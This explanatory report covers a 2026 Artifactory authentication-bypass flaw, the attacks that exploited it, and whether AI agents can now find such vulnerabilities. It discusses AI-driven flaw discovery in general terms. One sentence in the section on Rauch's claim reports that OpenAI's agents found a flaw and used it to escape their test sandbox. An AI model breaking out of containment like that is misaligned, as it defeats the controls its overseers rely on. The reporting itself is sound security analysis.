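# Guillermo Rauch's August 2026 post on the JFrog Artifactory authentication bypass and AI agents

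## What Artifactory is and why a login flaw in it matters

On 28 August 2026 the software company JFrog disclosed a critical security flaw in Artifactory, a server on which many companies store their finished software. The flaw could let a stranger act as the server's administrator without logging in. Two days later Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the cloud company Vercel, wrote on X that the flaw suggested AI agents can now find such vulnerabilities. Intruder's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), a web page that tracks discussion of the flaw, recorded about 345,000 views of his post. Within about three days of the disclosure, Elon Musk had replied in the same thread with a forecast that Free Press Journal used as a headline, *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End*.

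### How a package travels through Artifactory

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read and edit. A build server turns that text into files that a computer can install and run. Programmers call these files artifacts, which is where Artifactory gets its name. An artifact may be an installer, a library that other programs use, or a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. JFrog's *What Is Artifactory?* (2026) describes the product as a central place to store and distribute artifacts, including AI models, in more than 60 formats. The source code stays in other systems, such as Git.

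Suppose a programmer at an accounting software company corrects the sales tax calculation and submits the new code, which starts a build. The build server needs more than the company's own code, because modern programs rely heavily on free components that outsiders publish. According to JFrog, a typical organisation takes in over 450 new open-source packages every year. The build server requests each component from Artifactory. If Artifactory has no copy, it fetches one from a public registry and keeps it in what JFrog's *Repository Management* calls a remote repository, so later builds can go ahead even when the public registry is slow or down.

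The build server assembles the new tax package and uploads it, with a record of the build, to a local repository, which stores the company's own products. Test machines download the package and test it. If it passes, the company "promotes" it, which means clearing it for the next stage. JFrog's *Artifactory Overview* gives the usual order as build, test, promote, deploy. Other teams in the company can now use the tax package in their own programs. The customer's machine then checks for the latest version, downloads it and installs it, often with nobody watching.

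### What an intruder could change

An Artifactory administrator controls who may read, add, replace or delete files in these stores. An intruder with those rights could swap an outside component for a doctored copy, and every later build that used the component would include the doctored copy. The intruder could also replace the tax package after it had passed its tests, or copy programs the company wants to keep secret. The programmers could read through their source code and find nothing wrong, because the intruder would have tampered with the files stored in Artifactory.

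Artifactory also holds passwords and keys for the other systems it works with, so the damage can spread to those systems as well as to customers. Smith (2026), in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*, argues that security teams overlook repositories because they neither face the public like a website nor hold customer records like a database. John Watters, chief executive of the security firm iCounter, told SC Media that one compromised repository can lead to hundreds of victims. Watters was describing what could happen, and his firm sells services meant to prevent it.

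Zorz (2026) reported in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* that on 31 August attackers used the August flaw to break into an Artifactory server run by OpenInfra Europe, the regional arm of a foundation that supports open-source software for data centres. The organisation noticed on 15 September, when the server refused a legitimate user. It told everyone who had downloaded anything between 28 August and 15 September to stop using those downloads, remove them and treat them as potentially compromised. At the end of September it still could not say how far the damage went, and no one had shown that the intruders had altered any packages.

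Signing packages can keep a break-in at the repository from reaching customers. A company can sign each package with a secret cryptographic key, and the receiving machine can refuse any file whose signature does not match, so a doctored tax package would fail to install. Two of the security executives who spoke to SC Media recommended checks of this kind, arguing that trust in a package should not depend on the security of the server that stores it. JFrog sells signed bundles, which Artifactory protects from later changes, to customers on one of its enterprise subscriptions. Signing helps only if the intruder cannot get the key and the receiving machine checks the signature.

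### The vocabulary of software flaws

Authentication is the step at which a system establishes who a user is, while authorisation determines what that user may do. An authentication bypass lets someone use a system without proving who they are. Many of the other Artifactory flaws that JFrog published in the summer of 2026 required an attacker to already have an account. The August flaw required no account and gave the attacker administrator rights directly.

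A CVE number is the public catalogue number of a known flaw, made up of a year and a serial number, so everyone who discusses CVE-2026-82329 means the same defect. JFrog is one of the software makers allowed to assign these numbers to flaws in their own products. It reserved this one on the afternoon of 28 August and published the entry four hours later, according to the official record, MITRE's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026).

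The CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and anything from 9.0 up counts as critical. Where the harm stays within the vulnerable system, the score is roughly the sum of two parts:

- Exploitability, worth up to 3.9 points, depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it takes an account, and whether a user has to do something to help it along.
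- Impact, worth up to 5.9 points, depends on how far the attacker can read the system's data, alter it, or put the system out of action.

The August flaw got full marks on both, which gave it a score of 9.8. A flaw can reach 10 only if its rating also counts harm beyond the vulnerable system, and JFrog's rating counted none. The 9.8 therefore covers only damage to the Artifactory server, not harm to the accounting firm's customers.

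Severity scores also don't measure whether attackers use a flaw, so one that scores 9.8 may never be used in an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers have used in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, with dates by which federal agencies must fix them.

A zero-day is a flaw that someone finds or uses before the software's maker has a fix. The name refers to how many days the maker has had to deal with it. Once a fix exists, customers are still at risk until it is installed, and how long that takes depends on who runs the server. JFrog offers Artifactory as a cloud service, which it operates and updates, and as a self-hosted product, which customers run on their own machines. When JFrog disclosed the August flaw, it had already protected the affected cloud servers, and it told self-hosted customers to upgrade.

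Bissett (2026), in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day*, points out that JFrog supports each self-hosted version for 18 months and that its notice listed older versions neither as affected nor as fixed. The CVE record counts every version below the oldest fixed one as affected, though some owners might have taken the omission from JFrog's notice as good news. Customers on those older versions had to move to a newer one to get the fix, which can be awkward.

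An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. For example, it can change a piece of code, run it, read the error message and try again until the program works. JFrog lists agents alongside developers and build systems as consumers of what Artifactory stores, and it has added special repositories for the plugins and skills that coding agents load.

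### From finder to public notice

Someone who finds a flaw in good faith usually tells the maker privately first. The maker confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it, and writes and tests a patch, which is new code that removes it. The maker then releases the patch with a CVE number and a short notice, and the finder often publishes a fuller account later. Attackers can read the public notice too, so the patch should be ready when it appears. A criminal who finds the same flaw has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

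Two other Artifactory flaws from the same summer went through the usual disclosure process. Mascellino (2026), in *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks*, reports that the security firm Oligo told JFrog about them on 25 June. JFrog published its notices on 27 July and 12 August, and Oligo published its research on 20 August. The flaws scored 5.4 and 8.8.

A fix can reach a customer much faster. In July, OpenAI's models found zero-days in self-hosted Artifactory during a security evaluation, and OpenAI's security team reported them to JFrog. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Two days is probably close to the best case, because OpenAI was both the finder and a customer dealing with a security incident, and JFrog had an obvious interest in advertising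 its speed.

After JFrog disclosed the flaw, government agencies also issued warnings. On 1 September, four days after the disclosure, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) urged organisations to update and mentioned reports of attacks.

### JFrog, Vercel and Rauch

JFrog makes Artifactory and related products, including tools that scan packages for known flaws and block malicious ones. The company says it has about 6,600 organisations as customers, including a majority of the Fortune 100, the 100 largest American companies by revenue.

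Vercel runs a cloud platform where developers build and host websites and AI applications, and it makes Next.js, a widely used toolkit for building websites. 虎嗅网's *Vercel创始人：人类未来的核心工作是资本分配* (2026), a Chinese translation of a podcast interview with Rauch, puts Vercel's 2025 valuation at $9.3 billion. According to The Information's *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do*, Vercel profits from the spread of AI agents that write software, because that software needs somewhere to run.

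Rauch founded Vercel after more than a decade as an engineer. In an October 2026 interview, he said that when he first used cloud services, getting even a basic product to run seemed to take a month of configuration. His business gives him a stake in what agents can do, but he also warned in the interview that they can write two million tests that look rigorous and still deliver rubbish.

### Timeline, July to September 2026

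- 27 July: JFrog publishes notices for 13 Artifactory flaws and describes the zero-days that OpenAI's models found.
- 12 and 25 August: JFrog publishes notices for 29 more Artifactory flaws.
- 28 August: JFrog discloses CVE-2026-82329 and releases fixed versions.
- 30 August: Rauch posts about the flaw on X, in the thread where Musk makes his forecast.
- 31 August: Attackers begin to exploit the flaw and break into OpenInfra Europe's server.
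- 1 September: The security research group watchTowr reports attacks in the wild.
- 2 September: CISA adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and gives federal agencies until 5 September to fix it.
- 15 September: OpenInfra Europe discovers the break-in.

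## The flaw disclosed on 28 August 2026 and the attacks that followed

JFrog described the flaw in one sentence, saying that under default settings, an authentication weakness in Artifactory may let an attacker with network access but no account obtain administrator rights. It rated the flaw critical and gave no technical explanation.

Default settings are the ones the product comes with, so a customer could be exposed without having made any mistake. Network access means only that the attacker's computer can reach the server. Anyone can reach a server on the public internet, but if a company keeps it on an internal network, the attacker first needs another way in, such as an employee's infected laptop. The Stack, a technology news site, thought JFrog's wording played down how easy the attack was. CISA, in an assessment attached to the MITRE record, judged that attackers could automate the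 attack and that its technical impact was total.

### Affected and repaired versions

JFrog maintains several versions of Artifactory, called branches, and fixes each one separately. On 28 August it released a fixed version for each of the six branches it still supported.

| Branch | Affected, according to JFrog | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 7.161 | 7.161.0 to 7.161.19 | 7.161.20 |
| 7.146 | 7.146.0 to 7.146.36 | 7.146.38 |
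| 7.133 | 7.133.0 to 7.133.28 | 7.133.29 |
| 7.125 | 7.125.0 to 7.125.19 | 7.125.20 |
| 7.117 | 7.117.0 to 7.117.27 | 7.117.28 |
| 7.111 | 7.111.4 to 7.111.21 | 7.111.21 |

The list shows version 7.111.21 as both affected and fixed, and 7.146.37 as neither. The CVE record lists 7.111.21 as fixed and 7.146.37 as affected.

On 25 August JFrog had published notices for other flaws and told customers to move to 7.161.19 or 7.146.36. Anyone who did so promptly was running a vulnerable version three days later and had to upgrade again. Yasir Zahid of the security company Secure.com told SC Media that a recent update did not guarantee safety, and advised customers to compare their exact version number with the list of affected versions. The fix helped customers on the 7.111 branch only for a short time, because JFrog's support for that branch was due to end on 23 October, as Bissett noted.

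Only self-hosted customers had to act. JFrog offered a temporary settings change for those who could not upgrade quickly, but said upgrading was the best remedy.

Upgrading keeps out new intruders but does not remove an attacker who already has access. Fastly, a company that carries web traffic for other companies' sites, warned that administrator credentials attackers had already created would still work after the upgrade. It advised exposed customers to revoke every credential issued since 28 August and to look for accounts and changes they did not recognise. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck went further and told SC Media that customers should replace every administrator credential on any self-hosted server that had run a vulnerable version.

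### No named finder

Rauch presented the flaw as a sign of what AI agents can now do. His case would be much stronger if an agent had found it, but nothing in the official record shows that one did. Neither JFrog's notice nor the CVE record names who found it.

Credits are optional in CVE records. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026), the entry for another Artifactory flaw published on 12 August, JFrog credits Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI and marks the discovery as external. It left both details out of the record for CVE-2026-82329. According to The Stack, OpenAI also did not mention CVE-2026-82329 in its technical account of the earlier incident, in which its models had found Artifactory flaws during a security evaluation. The Stack concluded that it was unclear how the flaw had been found.

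A missing credit is weak evidence either way. JFrog's own engineers may have found the flaw while repairing the dozens of others they published that summer, or an outside finder may have asked to stay anonymous. An AI tool could have helped in either case. Neither document gives the date JFrog learned of the flaw, so it is unclear whether the company had been working on a fix for days or months.

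### The first week

JFrog published the CVE record on a Friday, at about 8:30 p.m. in central Europe. Within a little over an hour, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre had opened its own entry, *CVE-2026-82329* (2026).

On 28 August, Fastly saw no attempts to use the flaw against the sites it serves, and over the weekend it saw fewer than ten. It saw about 75,000 on Monday 31 August, but security companies and researchers sent about 73,000 of those to test for the flaw. Attackers broke into OpenInfra Europe's server that Monday, the first working day after the disclosure.

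On 1 September someone published a working exploit, a program that carries out the attack, and the day's count rose to about 171,000. By then the testers had almost stopped, and most of the traffic came from attackers. Single computers were each trying thousands of sites, and the number of addresses taking part grew from a handful to nearly 1,400 within a day. If OpenInfra Europe has its dates right, whoever broke into its server did so a day before the exploit was public, and had either worked out the attack themselves in the three days since the fix came out or obtained it privately.

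The security research group watchTowr reported on the same day that attackers were using the flaw. In a statement carried in The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical JFrog Artifactory Flaw to Mint Admin Tokens* (2026), Yordan Ganchev, a threat intelligence specialist at watchTowr, described attackers giving themselves administrator credentials and then listing the server's users, groups, stored credentials and links to other servers. Intruders survey a server this way before deciding what to take or change.

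watchTowr saw all this on honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Its evidence therefore showed that attackers had a method that worked and what they did first with it, but it did not show that any company had lost anything. Techzine added that the attacks came from a small number of addresses in various regions. watchTowr had not yet seen large-scale scanning, although it expected some. Fastly's figures for that day suggest that it had already begun.

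Fastly's count of attempts peaked at about 406,000 on 2 September. Most came from a single hosting provider, and whoever sent them did not first check whether a target ran Artifactory, so many must have reached machines that the flaw could not affect. The count is therefore poor evidence of how many servers were compromised, though it is good evidence of how much interest the flaw attracted.

CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on the same day and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. Under CISA's instructions, which the Dutch entry reproduces, agencies had to follow JFrog's guidance and CISA's requirements for checking whether an intruder had already got in, and stop using Artifactory if they could not protect it.

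The same Dutch entry shows that automated ratings can lag behind events. It includes a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. On 2 September, when attacks were already under way, the estimate was about 0.4%. The centre's own scoring also gave the flaw a lower priority because it counted Artifactory as an uncommon product.

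When Bissett read JFrog's notice on 3 September, it described the flaw and the fixes but did not mention exploitation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had included reports of attacks in its own notice on 1 September, based on what others had published, and it updated that notice when CISA listed the flaw.

### The backdoor attacks reported in September

Attackers had been breaking into self-hosted Artifactory servers since at least 15 August, two weeks before JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-82329. They used two older flaws, CVE-2026-42016 and CVE-2026-42018. The cloud security company Wiz uncovered these attacks, and The Hacker News reported Wiz's findings on 11 September in *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026).

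| Flaw | Notice published | What it allows, in general terms | Attacks seen by Wiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42016 | 27 July | A user with few rights can gain more | 15 August to 8 September, together with CVE-2026-42018 |
| CVE-2026-42018 | 12 August | A stranger can get an anonymous user's credential even where the owner has turned anonymous access off | 15 August to 8 September, together with CVE-2026-42016 |
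| CVE-2026-82329 | 28 August | A stranger can gain administrator rights | 1 to 8 September, on its own |

The two older flaws give a stranger control of the server only when combined, because the first supplies what the second lacks. Their severity scores did little to show this, since a CVSS score rates each flaw separately. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 8.1 for that flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026) lists 7.5 for the other. Both scores are below critical, so a security team that put off fixing less severe flaws would have left both open.

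JFrog had fixed both flaws before the attacks that Wiz saw. It fixed CVE-2026-42018 on the 7.146 branch on 28 April, but did not release the fix for the 7.133 branch until 12 August, three days before the first attack. Together, the two flaws threatened only older versions, because CVE-2026-42016 does not affect 7.133.11 or later. The new flaw, CVE-2026-82329, affected much newer versions, so it exposed customers who had kept fairly up to date and escaped the August break-ins.

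In some cases the attackers created a new administrator account less than five minutes after first contact. They left such accounts in place so that they could return. They also installed malicious plugins, add-ons that let them run their own code on the server, and in several cases a custom backdoor, a hidden program that let them control the machine remotely. Smith also lists web shells, hidden pages that serve much the same purpose. Wiz found no single attacker who had taken all these steps and concluded that several groups were exploiting CVE-2026-82329 independently.

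Coverage of Wiz's findings tended not to distinguish between the three flaws. Smith's article, for example, describes the backdoors without tying them to a particular flaw. The Hacker News describes the accounts, plugins and backdoors when discussing the two older flaws. On servers compromised through CVE-2026-82329, the flaw Rauch wrote about, it reports that attackers read the system's configuration and in several cases stole a shared secret that Artifactory servers use to recognise one another. That theft is serious and could help an intruder return, but the evidence that attackers planted backdoors through this flaw is weaker than the headlines suggest.

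On 11 September CISA also added the two older flaws to its catalogue. It gave agencies until 25 September to fix CVE-2026-42016, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026), whereas it had given them three days to fix CVE-2026-82329. The longer deadline fits a flaw that an outsider cannot use on its own, although by then attackers had been using it for almost four weeks.

### How many servers were open

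No one has published a reliable count of the Artifactory servers reachable from the internet. The Stack wrote in early September that the number was unclear, and it expected most organisations with mature security to keep Artifactory off public networks. JFrog's total of about 6,600 customers doesn't help much, because it includes cloud users and one customer may run many servers.

Wiz did measure how many servers still lacked the fixes. Smith reports these shares of the Artifactory installations that Wiz scanned:

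- CVE-2026-82329 was still exploitable in 49% two weeks after JFrog fixed it.
- CVE-2026-42018 was still unpatched in 62% after a month.
- CVE-2026-42016 was still present in 59% after six weeks.

All three periods end around 11 September, so the figures are close to a single snapshot. By then CVE-2026-82329 had been in CISA's catalogue for more than a week, and about half the servers were still vulnerable to it. Wiz commented that "patching velocity has been slow". The figures cover only the installations that Wiz could see, which may not be typical. They also do not separate servers on the public internet from those behind a company's defences, which are in much less danger if outsiders cannot reach them.

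Wiz found that the share of servers open to CVE-2026-82329 was 13 percentage points lower than the share open to the older CVE-2026-42018. This is odd because every version that fixes the newer flaw also fixes the older one, so at least as many servers should be open to the newer flaw. Very old servers may explain the gap. JFrog lists versions before 7.111.4 as affected by CVE-2026-42018, but its notice for CVE-2026-82329 leaves them out. If Wiz followed JFrog's lists, it would have counted a server that nobody had updated for a year or two as open only to the older flaw, although such a server is open to both according to the CVE record. Customers who changed the settings instead of upgrading could also account for some of the gap. If old servers are the main reason, the true share open to CVE-2026-82329 was higher than 49%.

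Some customers who upgraded were still exposed to one of the older flaws, CVE-2026-42016. JFrog lists every version before 7.133.11 as affected by it, including the versions that fix CVE-2026-82329 on the 7.111, 7.117 and 7.125 branches. The upgrade did stop the combined attack, because it closed CVE-2026-42018, but someone who already had an account on the server could still have tried to gain more rights.

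Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told Smith that security teams still decide what to patch first by whether a system faces the internet, and give less weight to how many other systems depend on it. Upgrading means taking the server out of service for a while, which gives its owner another reason to delay.

### Observed and feared damage

OpenInfra Europe is the only publicly named victim of CVE-2026-82329. It belongs to a foundation best known for OpenStack, free software that organisations use to build their own clouds. According to Zorz, OpenInfra Europe isolated the server as soon as it discovered the break-in. Its warning covered downloads starting three days before the break-in. That margin is sensible because an intruder with administrator rights may be able to tamper with the records that investigators use to establish when an attack began.

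Wiz saw other compromised servers, but the reports on its work do not identify their owners. On all of them and on watchTowr's decoys, the observed damage was to the Artifactory server itself. Intruders took control of it, read its settings, stole secrets and set up ways to get back in.

The larger fear was that the attackers would alter the software the server distributes. Ganchev warned that they could tamper with builds, move into other systems and send malicious changes to customers. Rauch wrote that with this flaw "you can basically poison everything". By the end of September, however, none of the reports had identified an altered package that reached a customer through any of the three flaws.

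Wiz found backdoors that let an attacker control Artifactory servers. It did not report finding any inside packages, where a backdoor would let an attacker into the machine of everyone who installed the package.

OpenInfra Europe took 15 days to discover its break-in. An intruder who replaced one file and locked nobody out might go unnoticed for longer.

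## Rauch's claim that AI agents can now find such flaws

Rauch wrote his post on 30 August, a day before the first known attack through the flaw, so his remark about poisoning everything was a judgement of what an intruder could do. He also wrote that the flaw suggested AI agents can now find such vulnerabilities.

### The post and the flaw it was about

Coverage of the thread focused on Musk and omitted the full text of Rauch's post. Free Press Journal reported Musk's reply without describing the post it answered. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced only Musk's forecast, with a time of 1:54 a.m. on 31 August. The forecast's post ID on X, which encodes the time of posting, shows that this is UTC. It was still 30 August in the United States, and Rauch must have posted earlier. The best record of Rauch's post is Intruder's page on CVE-2026-82329, which includes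 it among discussions of the flaw.

Several Artifactory flaws were in the news that week, so he could have meant another one. The main alternative is CVE-2026-66384, which The Stack describes as a critical flaw that OpenAI's agents found and used to escape the sandbox (closed environment) in which OpenAI was testing them. The two stories were easy to confuse. OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage from 31 August, links Musk's warnings to nine zero-days that OpenAI's models had found in Artifactory. It mentions neither Rauch nor the newer flaw, CVE-2026-82329. An automated summary is poor evidence of what Rauch had in mind, but it shows that the link to the newer flaw was not obvious to everyone.

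Rauch almost certainly meant CVE-2026-82329. JFrog had disclosed it two days earlier, and the harm he described fits a flaw that gives a stranger administrator access. His claim also fits this flaw better than the earlier ones. JFrog had said in July that OpenAI's models found those, so Rauch would have had no reason to say that they *suggested* agents could find such flaws. CVE-2026-82329 had no named finder, so he could have been guessing that an agent found it.

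Rauch's claim would be plainly true, but a month old, if it were about the July flaws. It is an inference when applied to CVE-2026-82329, and its strength depends on exactly what he was inferring.

### Three possible claims

A reader could take Rauch's remark in three ways, each of which needs different evidence:

- **An agent found this flaw.** This would take a statement from JFrog or from whoever found it. The official record credits no one.
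- **An agent could have found this flaw.** This would take proof that the agents of August 2026 could do work of the same difficulty.
- **Agents now find flaws of this kind regularly.** This would take many such finds, and some idea of how often agents search and come back with nothing.

Rauch's words best fit the claim that an AI agent could have found the flaw. "Can now find" describes an ability, and he presented it as something the flaw suggested, not something he knew. Accounts of the post do not support the claim that an agent discovered CVE-2026-82329. Rauch wrote about such flaws in general, which comes closer to claiming that agents find them regularly, but he did not say how often.

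The flaw alone is weak evidence for Rauch's claim. MITRE's record lists it under improper authentication, a broad category of mistakes that people were finding long before AI agents existed. A serious login flaw in a complicated product would not have been very surprising in 2026 even if agents had been useless at finding such flaws.

The number of flaws is stronger evidence. JFrog published notices for 42 other Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 25 August, which suggests that the way people searched for them had changed. But AI may not explain all of these finds. After OpenAI's models broke through Artifactory in July, JFrog's engineers and outside researchers had good reason to examine the product more closely, with or without AI.

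To test whether an agent could have found CVE-2026-82329, researchers could give a model trained before 28 August a vulnerable version of Artifactory, with no hint of where to look, and record how many attempts succeeded and what they cost. The model must have no hint because a fix narrows the search enormously. Willison (2026), in a blog entry published on the day JFrog disclosed the flaw, cited a report by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy saw attempts to exploit flaws in OCaml projects within minutes of programmers sharing the patches for discussion. In one case the first probes arrived in about ten minutes, although discussing a patch normally takes a few days and a release can reasonably follow within a week or two.

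Willison independently reached a conclusion close to Rauch's, that coding agents have become so good at finding flaws that the slightest hint can be enough. But the conclusion concerns an easier task, because Madhavapeddy's attackers knew that a flaw existed and roughly where it was, whereas the finder of CVE-2026-82329 may have known neither. He also inferred from the speed of the probes that automated systems were watching public code, which is reasonable but does not prove that an AI agent worked out the attack.

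### Rauch's own experience

Rauch's other public statements help explain why he would associate an unattributed flaw with AI. On 19 April 2026, he publicly described a serious attack on his own company, Vercel. The attackers had first compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used. They then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and got into some of Vercel's systems.

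Rauch called the attackers highly sophisticated and said they had moved with "surprising velocity and in-depth understanding of Vercel". He strongly suspected that they had been "significantly accelerated by AI". The next day, Cubbins (2026) reported on the technology site PiunikaWeb that Vercel's chief executive blamed AI for speeding up the breach.

The remark about understanding is the most relevant to Artifactory. Much of the work of finding a flaw is learning how someone else's system fits together, including which component checks a user's identity, which components trust that check, and what happens when they disagree. If AI helped outsiders learn Vercel's systems that quickly, it could presumably do the same for Artifactory. A self-hosted product is in some ways easier to study, since a researcher can install a copy and examine it for as long as necessary without alerting anyone.

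The April breach, however, is limited evidence about whether AI agents can find such flaws. According to Rauch, the attackers got in through a compromised tool and an employee's account, so they may not have needed to find a new software flaw. He only suspected that they used AI, based at least partly on how quickly and knowledgeably they moved. A skilled human team might have done the same, especially since Vercel publishes the code of Next.js and documents its platform in detail. As head of the company that had just been breached, Rauch also had a reason to describe the attackers as formidable.

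Two months earlier, an autonomous system built by the security company Aikido had found and reproduced a high-severity flaw affecting websites on Vercel, according to IT Brief Asia's *AI uncovers 'SvelteSpill' flaw in Vercel SvelteKit apps* (2026). The system does penetration testing, which means trying to break into software with its owner's permission. The flaw affected sites built with SvelteKit, a web development toolkit, in its default configuration, and could expose pages meant for a logged-in user to someone else. Vercel fixed it across its platform, so its customers didn't need to do anything.

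This discovery supports Rauch's claim better than the April breach does, because an AI system found the flaw and the flaw was new. Like CVE-2026-82329, the flaw gave an outsider access, under default settings, to something that should have required a login. It was less serious because an attacker needed a user to follow a malicious link, and gained access only to that user's pages rather than control of a server.

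In a July 2026 post, Rauch called AI far better than people at most economically relevant tasks but poor at writing. In his October interview, he warned about agents that produce huge numbers of worthless tests. These views are consistent if what matters is whether someone can check the result. A weak essay can look finished, and a useless test can pass. An authentication bypass is much easier to check, because an agent can try it on a test server and see whether it becomes administrator. It can then discard failed attempts and keep trying, at any hour and on many copies at once.

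Rauch did not make that argument explicitly in the accounts of the thread, but it is the strongest one available to him. By that argument, CVE-2026-82329 looks like a natural target for an agent, because exploiting it required no account, no unusual settings and no help from a user. The argument is also consistent with all his reservations about AI in other kinds of work.

### Finds by others

An even closer parallel appeared on 17 August, thirteen days before Rauch's post, when PentesterLab (2026) told readers of its security newsletter that an AI agent had found a serious chain of flaws in Artifactory in four hours. The newsletter's writer, who had spent years building training exercises on some of the weaknesses involved, called the chain a dream intrusion and added, "The irony is that an agent got there first".

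That one case supports Rauch's claim more than anything in his own history does, because it involved the same product, its date fits the claim, and the result impressed a specialist. It makes it quite likely that an agent could have found CVE-2026-82329, although that flaw may have been harder or easier to find. Some flaws are easy to see, while others depend on a rare combination of conditions, and JFrog's notice alone does not explain CVE-2026-82329 well enough for outsiders to judge how hard it was to find.

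JFrog has been as emphatic as Rauch about this ability in general. In its account of the July findings, JFrog (2026) called AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines". According to an update to that account, the full chain of events in OpenAI's evaluation took 3 million GPU hours, equivalent to running 10,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for twelve and a half days. That total covers much more than the search for Artifactory flaws, so it does not show how much computing time is needed to find one. Still, when a success is reported without its computing time, readers cannot tell whether it took a small, routine search or an enormous one.

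By November the cost could be very low. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, described how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on for the website software WordPress. More than 40,000 sites used the add-on.

Otto's experience extends Rauch's claim by showing that finding a critical flaw no longer requires an expert or a budget. But it also falls short of the claim. Otto wrote that AI *helped* him, so a person was still directing the search, and a WordPress add-on is usually much smaller and less closely examined than a product that large companies depend on.

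These cases are enough to say that AI now regularly finds serious flaws. The people involved were unconnected and worked on different software, and in at least two cases an AI system did the searching itself. Fewer examples support the narrower claim that agents regularly find flaws as severe as CVE-2026-82329 in products as important as Artifactory. People also publish their successes far more readily than their failures. An agent that needed four hours on one product may have spent weeks on others and found nothing, and without a record of those attempts nobody can calculate a success rate.

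Security researchers could have helped to settle how far the claim holds, but the thread soon turned to Musk's forecast. The forecast had 1.54 million views when Marcus copied it, more than four times the number Intruder recorded for Rauch's post. Free Press Journal described a split between people who looked forward to productivity gains and people who feared for white-collar jobs. These groups were not discussing whether an agent could have found the Artifactory flaw, and neither Free Press Journal nor Marcus quotes a security researcher on the question. Musk did mention hacking, recalling a remark by Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, about AI's aptitude for it.

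### What Vercel sells

Rauch has a commercial interest in people believing his claim. On its website, Vercel groups several products, including a toolkit for building AI applications, under the name "Agent Stack". The company also sells protection against flaws, and has opened a public trial of Security Review, which checks a customer's code for vulnerabilities each time a programmer uploads a change to GitHub, where many companies keep their source code. If the service finds a problem, a Vercel AI agent can propose a fix.

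A company that believes attackers are using agents to find flaws has an obvious reason to want its own agent. The claim also gives a hesitant buyer reason to think such a tool might work, since an agent that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner.

Rauch also has a business reason not to make this claim. Every improvement in finding flaws puts Vercel's own products at risk, as Aikido's discovery showed. By saying publicly that agents can now find critical flaws, he invites customers to wonder about Vercel's code.

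Most of the others who vouch for AI's ability also have something to sell. Aikido offers the testing system whose success it announced. JFrog sells security products, and a flaw in its own software is less embarrassing if finding it took an exceptionally capable AI. PentesterLab is the exception. It makes its money teaching people to find flaws themselves, so it had little to gain from reporting that an agent had found one first.

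## Which Artifactory flaws AI agents are known to have found

Artifactory is a good test of Rauch's claim because AI models had already searched it for flaws in the months before he posted. JFrog published notices for 43 Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with one in the nearly two years before. OpenAI's researchers are credited with finding at least eleven of the 43, and the security testing company NetSPI found two more with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. A researcher also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find a way into Artifactory in four hours. No one has said who or what found CVE-2026-82329, the flaw Rauch wrote about.

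### The flaws and their finders

JFrog's notices do not say who found any of the 43 flaws, although its older notices often named the finder. The credits to OpenAI come from the CVE records, which JFrog writes separately. JFrog's *Potential authentication bypass leading to privilege escalation in Artifactory* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-66014, credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI. JFrog's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-65921, credits Matthew Bryant, also of OpenAI. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), a copy of that flaw's record, lists Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI, whom JFrog also credited with CVE-2026-69105. According to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, at least three more records name OpenAI researchers.

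OpenAI's credit for another four flaws is less certain. It comes from a count by the news site BleepingComputer, which ToolsLib (2026) repeated in a blog post written with AI.

| Flaw | Notice published | Severity | Credited finder | Documented role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-66014 | 27 July | 8.8, high | Amy Burnett, OpenAI | OpenAI's models probably found it |
| CVE-2026-65921 | 27 July | 8.8, high | Matthew Bryant, OpenAI | OpenAI's models probably found it |
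| CVE-2026-65923 and CVE-2026-66018 | 27 July | Medium | OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's models probably found them |
| CVE-2026-65617 and CVE-2026-66015 | 27 July | High | OpenAI, according to BleepingComputer | OpenAI's models probably found them |
| CVE-2026-65924 and CVE-2026-65925 | 27 July | Medium | OpenAI, according to BleepingComputer | OpenAI's models probably found them |
| CVE-2026-65618 | 27 July | Medium | An OpenAI researcher | Unclear |
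| CVE-2026-42018 | 12 August | 7.5, high | NetSPI, by its own account | Claude helped people analyse the code |
| CVE-2026-69107 | 12 August | Medium | NetSPI, by its own account | Claude helped people analyse the code |
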